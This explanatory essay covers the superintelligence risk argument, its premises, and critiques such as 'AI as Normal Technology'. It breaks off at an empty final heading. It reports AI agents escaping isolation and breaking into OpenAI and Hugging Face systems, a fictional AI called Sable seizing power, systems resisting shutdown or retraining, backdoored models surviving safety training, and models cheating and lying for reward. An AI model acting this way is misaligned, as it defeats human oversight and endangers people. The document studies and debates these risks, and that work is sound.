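# The superintelligence argument and its mathematics: what the critics say and how risk researchers answer

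## The superintelligence argument as its defenders make it

People who accept the superintelligence argument expect continued progress in artificial intelligence (AI) to produce a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. They think such a system could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its future. Both are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. A milestone short of superintelligence is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary and some disputes depend on which one a writer is using. The argument is about sixty years old, and for most of that time only a few mathematicians, philosophers and internet writers discussed it. In September 2026, two members of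 the US Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

### How developers make a current model

The argument concerns systems that nobody has built yet, but it relies heavily on how developers build current ones. A model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values for these and a large body of text, the training data. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and a program measures the prediction's error, called the loss. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates a small change to each parameter that would reduce the loss. If θ stands for all the parameters together, L(θ) for the loss and η for a small step size, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Developers repeat this step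 an enormous number of times on many thousands of chips, and people in the field call the total amount of calculation computing power.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and works by trial and error. The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores reflect what human raters prefer. For programming or mathematics, they can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code runs.

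Engineers never write down what the finished model will do. Müller (2020) observed in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the model uses. Defenders of the superintelligence argument base one of their main premises on that fact.

### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) starts the history with Alan Turing. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the argument much of its present form in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine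 would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to show them how to control it.

The American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began as an enthusiast for superintelligence but later defected from the optimists' camp, as the journalist Jesse Singal puts it in *Will AI Kill You?*. Yudkowsky's paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) set out much of the later case for worrying about superintelligence. He also founded the rationalist movement, which gathered around his writing and the forum LessWrong and whose members try to overcome their biases and reason more clearly. It overlaps with effective altruism, which applies a similar outlook to charity. Many people who now work on catastrophic AI risk came through one of these groups, but Geoffrey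 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural network research, became worried while working in mainstream computer science.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wider academic public in *Superintelligence* (2014), which laid out the two theses about goals that most later versions rely on. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and many other senior researchers signed a short statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's central claim is that people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default. MIRI had published a shorter statement of the same case, *The Problem*, on its website in February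 2025. According to the LessWrong posting of *The Problem*, MIRI's staff wrote it independently of the book.

### How the dispute became front-page news

In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, still treated the subject as one the public had dropped. More than 30,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause a few years before, and then attention moved to using AI for work and school.

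In July a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the isolation OpenAI had set up for them, coordinated, and broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. According to Singal, OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. Then, on September 8, the young researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. He had worked at both companies and said both were "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, attributes that month's alarm largely to this resignation and the events that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on companies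 and governments to jointly slow the improvement of AI models and let outside observers monitor the work. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon endorsed its main point.

It is not clear why Coxon's departure had this effect. Several members of OpenAI's superintelligence safety team resigned in 2024 with similar complaints and got much less attention. The most likely explanation is that by September 2026 the public knew of a concrete incident.

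The warnings have continued. In early October the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gave even odds that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. In November Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF and until 2026 head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three public lectures on the case. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and no human could stop them. Late that month, Common Dreams reported, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that the industry should leave its default path. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta's own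 work. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

### The argument in seven premises

Defenders state the case in different orders and lengths. Most statements of it contain these claims:

1. AI progress will continue past the human level.
2. AI systems will speed up AI research.
3. Intelligence does not fix goals: a very capable system could pursue almost any end.
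4. Most goals make power useful.
5. Developers cannot yet instil the goals they want.
6. So, if development goes on as it is, catastrophe is likely.
7. The stakes outweigh almost everything else.

Claim 6 is the conclusion drawn from claims 1 to 5, and claim 7 is a value judgement that makes that conclusion a reason to act.

The argument that AI can progress past the human level starts from the absence of any known ceiling there. MIRI notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that adding computing power can be as simple as connecting more chips, whereas the size of the birth canal limited the evolution of the human brain. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that went in three days from knowing nothing about the game of Go to beating any human, without studying any human games. Go is a favourable example because it has fixed rules and a clear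 winner, so a program can play against itself and learn from every result. Much of science and politics has no such score. The hardware comparison supports the claim that better minds than ours are possible. The claim that present methods will reach them soon is a forecast, and MIRI presents it as one. In 2025 its researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

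The claim that AI speeds up AI research is a modern version of Good's loop. Software is easy to copy and revise, so a system that does research well can soon work on its own successor. MIRI asks readers to picture a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do. Every calendar week would bring a little over 190 years of thought. MIRI concedes that this would not mean that much technological progress, because experiments take time, but answers that fast thinkers would plan carefully and run simulations, as designers of space probes already do. How much the wait for experiments would slow them down is an empirical question that the thought experiment cannot settle. Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research.

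Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. It rests on the idea that working out how to reach a goal is different from having that goal. Making Stockfish, the leading chess program, stronger does not change its goal of checkmate. Nor does knowing about ethics guarantee ethical goals, since a system can give the approved answers in an ethics test because those answers score well. The thesis concerns what is possible, not which goals real systems will have, so it does not by itself imply disaster. Defenders of the superintelligence argument use it to reject the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind just because it is intelligent.

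Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, supports the claim that most goals make power useful. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* quotes him as holding that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". The reasoning is that a system is less likely to achieve its goal if somebody switches it off or retrains it towards a different one, so staying in operation and resisting retraining both help. Money, computing power and influence help with nearly any goal. None of this requires fear or ambition in the human sense, just as the chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win.

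The argument requires a system that pursues an outcome persistently over a long period. MIRI answers that this persistence comes with competence. Anyone who wants an AI to run a large engineering project wants it to notice obstacles and find ways round them, and a developer's attempt to interfere is one more obstacle. In the July incident, the agents broke the law in single-minded pursuit of a task, which Singal takes as a clear, low-stakes instance of what the defenders had predicted. Christiano goes further and thinks the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, though he notes that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim at full control. Those missing elements would turn a break-in into a catastrophe, so the incident supports the defenders' claim about the means an AI would use more than their claim that the outcome would be catastrophic.

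Defenders spend most of their effort arguing that developers cannot yet give AI systems the goals they want. Researchers call this problem alignment, and MIRI divides it in two. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would still be safe if a very capable system pursued it as far as possible. Inner alignment is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment more basic because gradient descent selects for behaviour that scores well in training, and many different inner goals could produce the same behaviour.

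The defenders' favourite illustration is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans on a very simple target, the spread of their genes. It produced a mix of drives, such as hunger, lust and a liking for sweet things, that served the target in the environment where humans evolved. In the modern environment, people use contraception and eat junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a parallel story about a chatbot that a company trains to keep users engaged. Once it becomes superintelligent, it prefers artificial chat partners, or meaningless strings of characters that set off its inner measure of engagement, and it has no further use for the users. The analogy is weak in one respect, because engineers can inspect the results as they go and change the training, while evolution could do neither. MIRI partly grants this when it says that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

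There is also some direct evidence. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to behave badly on a hidden cue and found that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had put the behaviour there on purpose, the result shows how hard a hidden tendency can be to remove but is little evidence of how often one arises unprompted. Christiano's evidence is closer to ordinary practice. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that its methods would not scale to superintelligence, because they rely on people who can judge the system's work.

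MIRI adds that the usual remedy of testing and correcting a system may fail, because the tests take place while the system is unable to take over. A hostile but patient system would also behave well under those conditions. The decisive test would come only when the system was able to take over, and it could not be repeated.

The defenders then argue that a superintelligence whose goals have nothing to do with people would be catastrophic. It would want matter and energy that people need to live, and it would have reason to remove the one species that could build it a rival. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass at a construction site. Some economists reply, citing Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, that even a far superior party gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the law fails once the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading, and gives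 the example of horses, whose numbers fell once people had cars. It also argues that most of the goals a system might end up with would be bad for us. This is an inference from the range of possible minds to the mind somebody will actually build, and much of the argument depends on whether it is sound.

The defenders say least about the stakes, perhaps because they expect little dispute. The death of everyone now alive would be an immense loss on almost any moral view. Some defenders add the value of all the people who might have lived later, which raises the stakes much further, but the argument doesn't depend on this addition.

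### The near-certain version and the moderate one

Two rather different positions are called the superintelligence argument. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence. They mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. According to a sympathetic *Book Review* on LessWrong, the claim applies if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly present circumstances, with techniques close to current ones. The reviewer agrees with it if "probably" is added before "dies". MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

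The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist, speaks for a larger group. In his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Alexander (2025) describes most people in AI safety as uncertain, confused and looking for the least bad small steps. They think the technology will probably be exciting and transformative, with a "5 or 15 or 30 percent" chance that it turns against humanity. Hinton and Bengio ask people for similar things, although Hinton's own estimates of the risk have ranged from 10% to above half. Christiano and Irving stand between the two positions.

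The near-certain version of the argument requires much more confidence in each premise. If the conclusion needs premises 1 to 5, and each is 98% likely given the earlier ones, all five hold with a probability of about 90%. At 80% each, the probability is 33%, and at 60% each it is still 8%. So a person can have serious doubts about every premise and still agree with Alexander, but someone who accepts MIRI's figure can have hardly any doubt about any of them. MIRI's researchers would object to treating the argument as a single series of premises, since they believe that many separate paths lead to the same outcome. A sceptic could object that the argument needs more than five premises.

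| Premise | What the near-certain version needs | What the moderate version needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Progress passes the human level | It happens unless governments stop it | A real chance that it happens within decades |
| 2. AI speeds up AI research | A jump too sudden for correction, or people who waste the time they get | Nothing strict; a faster pace raises the risk |
| 3. Intelligence does not fix goals | True | True |
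| 4. Most goals make power useful | True of practically any system capable enough to matter | True of some systems that people build |
| 5. Developers cannot instil the right goals | No adequate solution arrives in time | A solution is not assured |
| 6. Catastrophe is likely | Above 90% | Some percent or more |
| 7. The stakes outweigh almost everything | Hardly any theory of value, given the odds | A reason to bear large costs for a danger that may never come |

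The two camps disagree most clearly in the row on AI research. The book tells a story about an AI named Sable, which becomes far more intelligent when its makers run it on all their chips at once. It sneaks its aims into the consumer version, gathers money and helpers in secret, and releases a disease that makes humanity dependent on it for cures. Alexander instead pictures many competing AIs improving gradually over years. He thinks the authors added the sudden jump as an extra assumption to reach their own picture, in which one AI goes from safe to dangerous before anybody notices. He has argued with them about it and says he still does not understand why they expect it. As far as he can tell, they also believe that a slower pace would make no difference because the companies would waste the time, which is a claim about institutions that needs separate evidence.

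Lawfare names three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. These open questions seriously weaken a claim of more than 90%, but they weaken the moderate version much less, because it is partly a claim that nobody knows the answers.

Alexander acknowledges a difficulty in the moderates' case. One objection is that the danger depends on a series of uncertain steps and may be a century away. He answers that any reasonable choice of numbers puts the chance of the full disaster in the next decade at 5 or 10% or more, though he offers little support for this. He then admits that people cite similar figures for falling sperm counts, collapsing fertility and dying insects, and that he mostly ignores them. If the world had acted on every such warning, he argues,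 it would have upended society dozens of times for nothing, and fear of overpopulation did lead to millions of forced sterilisations. But he also notes that experts called a coming pandemic speculative in the early weeks of COVID-19. He knows of no decisive argument for treating AI differently, so he relies on practical judgement and on the thought that people must forestall a superintelligence because it would leave them no time to react.

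The two versions also lead to different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that bans further AI progress, inspectors for any large collection of AI chips, a ban on research that makes training more efficient, and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres in states that defy these rules. Alexander's camp wants AI companies to be honest and transparent, wants research into how AI systems form goals, and hopes to decide on further measures when the danger is clearer. That division has blurred lately. Christiano, who claims much less certainty than MIRI, thinks developers should probably slow down now.

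### What the critics deny

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in 2025 and since revised, gives the best account of the disagreement. It covers almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and writers. The researchers used a group of language models to break down what each guest said about AI risk into conclusions and premises, including unstated ones, and to sort the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. They then compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments by different speakers. In 82% of the pairs the conclusions contradicted each other, and for these they used the models to look for root disagreements, meaning those that would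 remain if the speakers settled everything else.

Causal claims made up 40% of the roots but only 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the roots but only 11% of the premises. Disputes over current facts had about half as large a share of the roots as of the premises, and disputes over values made up 11% of the roots and 17% of the premises. One example compares Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a leading optimist, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one.

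Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, so the extraction seems reliable. The sample is a larger concern because it consists of people who accepted an invitation to talk for hours about technology, and may include few critics whose objections are ethical. The study also does not judge who is right.

With that caution, the catalogue of arguments and the critics who have written since give a fair idea of who denies what. Ten speakers, the largest group of optimists on the podcast, reject premise 1 in its near-term form and see no credible path from present methods to superintelligence. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein takes the same view outright and sees the danger in "technofascists" who control the software, as Common Dreams reports. One speaker rejects premise 2, arguing that science already consumes exponentially more resources for roughly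 steady output. Five dispute premise 4, saying that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection and that a designed machine would lack it. Others think that real intelligence involves weighing many goals against one another, so a brilliant mind with a single ruinous aim makes no sense. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker continues his dispute with Alexander about what intelligence is.

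Several guests dispute premise 5 because they expect developers to learn control step by step, as engineers have with other machines. Eight consider AI a tool without a will of its own and fear the people who use it, as does Franzen. Alexander replies that both dangers could be real and that evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Some critics accept much of the moderate version and reject only the near-certain one. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists published critiques of the book, including pieces by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill, who both take catastrophic AI risk seriously.

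Other critics attack the support for the premises rather than the premises themselves. They argue that the theorems prove less than their users claim, or that the probabilities have no data behind them. Christiano agrees about the probabilities, since there is no model or class of similar past events from which to derive one, but he still thinks the risk is high.

Ethical critics object to premise 7. Some, such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, trace the concern for humanity's far future to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Others make a milder, related criticism, questioning why anyone should trust the community behind the argument. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in the *New York Times* that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders reflects how rationalists have always spoken about AI and is no sign that these leaders have seen special evidence. Singal, who discloses that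 he is a friend of effective altruism and a donor to it, replies that a subculture's oddness has no bearing on whether its claims are true. He adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom Newport holds up as a calmer voice, has more to lose from public alarm than almost anyone. Newport's point still somewhat weakens one kind of evidence, the number of insiders who are worried. If many of them learned the argument in the same place, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

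## The case that AI is an ordinary technology

Most of the optimists on the podcast deny one premise or another of the superintelligence argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a complete alternative. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform economies over decades while people and organisations stay in control. The essay appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Commentators have contrasted the two texts ever since.

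In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduced their thesis to the claim that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, and that many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society, which gives people many chances to shape those effects. By "normal" they do not mean minor or predictable. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so they think neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their thesis.

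### Why better models need not mean fast change

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Methods are techniques such as the large language models behind chatbots. Applications are the products that companies build with them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. The spread of adoption through society, which they call diffusion, may require new kinds of organisation, new norms and new laws. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a developer trains a better language model, another company builds a legal research tool on it, and then somebody has to persuade law firms to use the tool. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden jump in methods need not cause a sudden jump in the economy.

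"AI as Normal Technology" takes its main historical example, the electrification of factories, from the work of the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had hardly any visible effect on productivity. Factory owners found that electricity did not save them much while the rest of the factory stayed as it was. The gains came once they had redesigned the whole layout around the production line. The redesign gave workers more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train differently. Managers also had to develop new ways of controlling the process by trial and error across many industries, and a better dynamo would not have made any of these changes much quicker.

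Building applications takes time too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in methods as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. With machine learning, programmers could collect examples instead of working out the logic of every task. Large language models then made a translation program almost trivial to build. But they argue that effort has not fallen in this way for important tasks that are hard to simulate and in which mistakes have serious consequences. They therefore object to the idea of a top rung, an AGI that does everything without further product development. AlphaZero, which learned by self-play as AlphaGo Zero did, mastered chess in hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because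 nobody could safely test an unreliable car at full scale.

A system may be able to do a task but still fail too often for anyone to depend on it, a problem Kapoor and Narayanan call the capability-reliability gap. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who doesn't yet suspect it. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported that Kapoor and Narayanan have since joined other researchers in proposing that developers of AI agents measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

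The evidence on adoption mostly fits this account. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) draws on a US Census survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take almost ten more years to reach 80%, and using AI at all is much easier than reorganising a business around it. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

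One would expect AI to change the software industry fastest. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict if writing code was only one of several obstacles to finishing a product that people want. Even so, 30% more releases is a large effect for such a new technology.

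Revenue growth suggests the opposite. A reader commenting on the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the growth in what customers pay for AI should count for much more than stories about firms struggling with it. Sherwood News put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $20 billion for 2025, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Payment is better evidence of real use than sign-ups are, though a few industries could account for much of the revenue.

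Some barriers also fall faster than the electrification example suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models (which reason at length before answering) to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which selected the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a success for patient product-building. It also shows that a developer can remove an obstacle almost overnight when the obstacle is a menu that users ignore. Rebuilding a hospital's procedures takes longer, and most of the economic value probably depends on changes of that kind.

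### Power, and who keeps it

Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate argument for safety, since slow adoption does not by itself make AI safe. They think the word "intelligence" confuses the discussion and that power matters instead, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people working with its help.

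Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger in two steps, in which rising capability gives AI systems power and that power then leads to a loss of human control. People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it will have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to intervene at the first step, by keeping capable systems from gaining power.

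Narayanan and Kapoor offer a test of their claim about human ability. Machines beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but they think few important tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their premise, since they count tools and training as part of human ability. That clarification is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to disprove, because better AI can also improve the human side of the comparison unless the test fixes in advance which tools people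 may use.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems beat debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not strictly contradict the prediction, which covers only persuasion against people's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an experiment involving a £20 donation because people often give to charity voluntarily. But they also argued that skilled humans are close to the ceiling in persuasion, and the new result makes that less plausible.

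On control, "AI as Normal Technology" argues against picturing AI as a giant mind in a box. It also argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. It recommends methods engineers already use. Auditors can check a system before and after release, monitors can call in a human when behaviour looks wrong, and circuit breakers can stop the system at a set threshold. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. The paper predicts that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory work shifted from manual labour to running machines.

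Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do most of the work of keeping AI under control, with regulation filling the gaps, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their example is again self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, whereas Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media went differently, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm, so companies faced few consequences and regulators were slow to act. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble social media. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about who will hold power.

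Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual testing to limit misalignment. They argue that no one would give a more important job to a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly. They grant that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard deception as an engineering problem. They say developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to catch deception, and add defences outside the model. MIRI replies that a patient system would behave well in every test until it could win. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the advantage of inspecting a model's internals depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it.

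"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research may show that the true risk is zero. It compares this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before more measurements all but ruled out an impact. This is a convincing argument for doing research, but it gives little reason to be confident that the risk is low before the research is done.

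### Laboratories, agents and attackers

Critics of the essay reply that the dangerous steps may not depend on slow institutions. An AI company can use its own model for research without a regulator's approval or customers willing to change their habits. Anthropic, using its own models to make the ratings, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026. If the superintelligence argument depends on what happens at a few laboratories, the pace at which law firms and hospitals adopt AI is little evidence for or against it.

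Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI improving its own design would not produce superintelligence, because the main bottlenecks lie outside the system. Valuable knowledge often comes from drug trials or from trying out policies on real people, and a better algorithm cannot remove the burden these experiments place on society. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

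That is a strong reply to predictions of sudden mass unemployment. It is weaker against predictions of a takeover, since a hostile system would need a narrower set of skills than one meant to be useful to every hospital and factory. It would need skills such as breaking into computers and deceiving people, and it could practise some of them in simulation. The reply therefore works against takeover predictions only if such skills also require long experience in the outside world.

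The July break-in at Hugging Face tests the claim about control. Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* (2026) describes two opposite readings. Some people see an early outbreak of machine civilisation, in which agents formed institutions and sacrificed themselves for the group. Sceptics see an ordinary security failure, with poorly isolated software, exposed passwords and excessive access rights. The sceptics' reading fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view quite well, because least privilege is the standard remedy for excessive access rights. But they locate the risks in deployment, and this harm came during an internal evaluation, before anybody had released the system. The organisation that failed to apply the ordinary controls was also one of the world's leading AI developers, with every commercial reason to apply them. The incident therefore weakens the assumption that companies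 will put such controls in place before something goes wrong, though it doesn't show that the controls would fail against a more capable system.

The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the essay's argument about jobs but thinks the risks from cyberattacks and biology make AI abnormal enough to justify extraordinary action by government. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). They concede that human attackers can use AI without waiting for the slow process of adoption by organisations. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

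Kapoor and Narayanan argue against the alternative, nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. Nonproliferation worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so governments would need ever harsher controls to keep dangerous capabilities scarce. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens those who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government restricted encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, before encryption became the basis of online banking.

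"AI as Normal Technology" favors investing in resilience. Security tools such as fuzzers, which automatically search for flaws in software, have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Defenders benefited more from them than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances.

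Resilience is difficult to build because it depends on the same slow institutions that hold back adoption. Schools, hospitals and power grids would all need better defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the US government is good at this kind of work. They do not expect a smooth transition. If attackers adopt AI quickly while hospitals are slow to improve their defences, slow diffusion becomes a source of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that spreading AI widely, for example through open models, would help society cope with normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. No compromise removes this conflict. They recommend spreading AI cautiously and being ready to change course.

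### Markets and bureaucracies instead of minds

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi object to how the question is framed. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they argue that a large language model should be compared to a market or a bureaucracy. They build on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which described large models as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated. On this view, a chatbot's user is dealing, at a distance, with the people who wrote its training text, even though the user seems to be talking to a machine.

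The central idea is "coarse-graining", which means replacing a complicated reality with a simpler summary that people can act on. The economist Herbert Simon argued that human minds are too limited to find the best solution to most problems, so people settle for good enough ones and build institutions to help. A market reduces everything about a product to a price, and a census sorts a population into categories. A language model likewise summarizes an enormous body of text. Farrell and Shalizi ask what any such summary leaves out and who benefits. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers needn't inspect every load. The grades made a national market possible, but they also let grain elevator owners mix in just enough good grain to sell poor grain at a higher grade. This came at the farmers' expense, and they struggled to explain what was wrong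 with a system that looked merely technical.

They apply this to the hope that AI agents will replace civil servants and carry out a leader's orders without distortion. Officials constantly weigh goals that can't be measured on a common scale. The US Work Projects Administration, for example, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. Software can optimise only after somebody has decided how much each goal counts, which is the political question the officials had to answer. Statistical models also trade accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones. A human official who meets a strange case may come to understand the rule differently, whereas a model may apply its old pattern with misplaced confidence.

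All this is persuasive about government but has less force against the fear of extinction. Farrell and Shalizi say that markets and bureaucracies, which have no intentions, can be indifferent or hostile to the people they affect, so AI could be harmful even if it is not a mind. The superintelligence argument needs only a system that keeps working towards an outcome. They do cite research by Hägele and colleagues (2026) suggesting that models become less coherent the longer they reason and that larger scale does not readily cure this. If that holds for future systems, it would count against the persistence the argument requires. They also make the more general point that any AI will work from an incomplete picture of the world, but so do people, and this has not kept people from acquiring power. They offer no predictions, and want the debate to focus on what AI is already doing to institutions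 rather than on whether it will transform the human condition.

### What would count against the normal view

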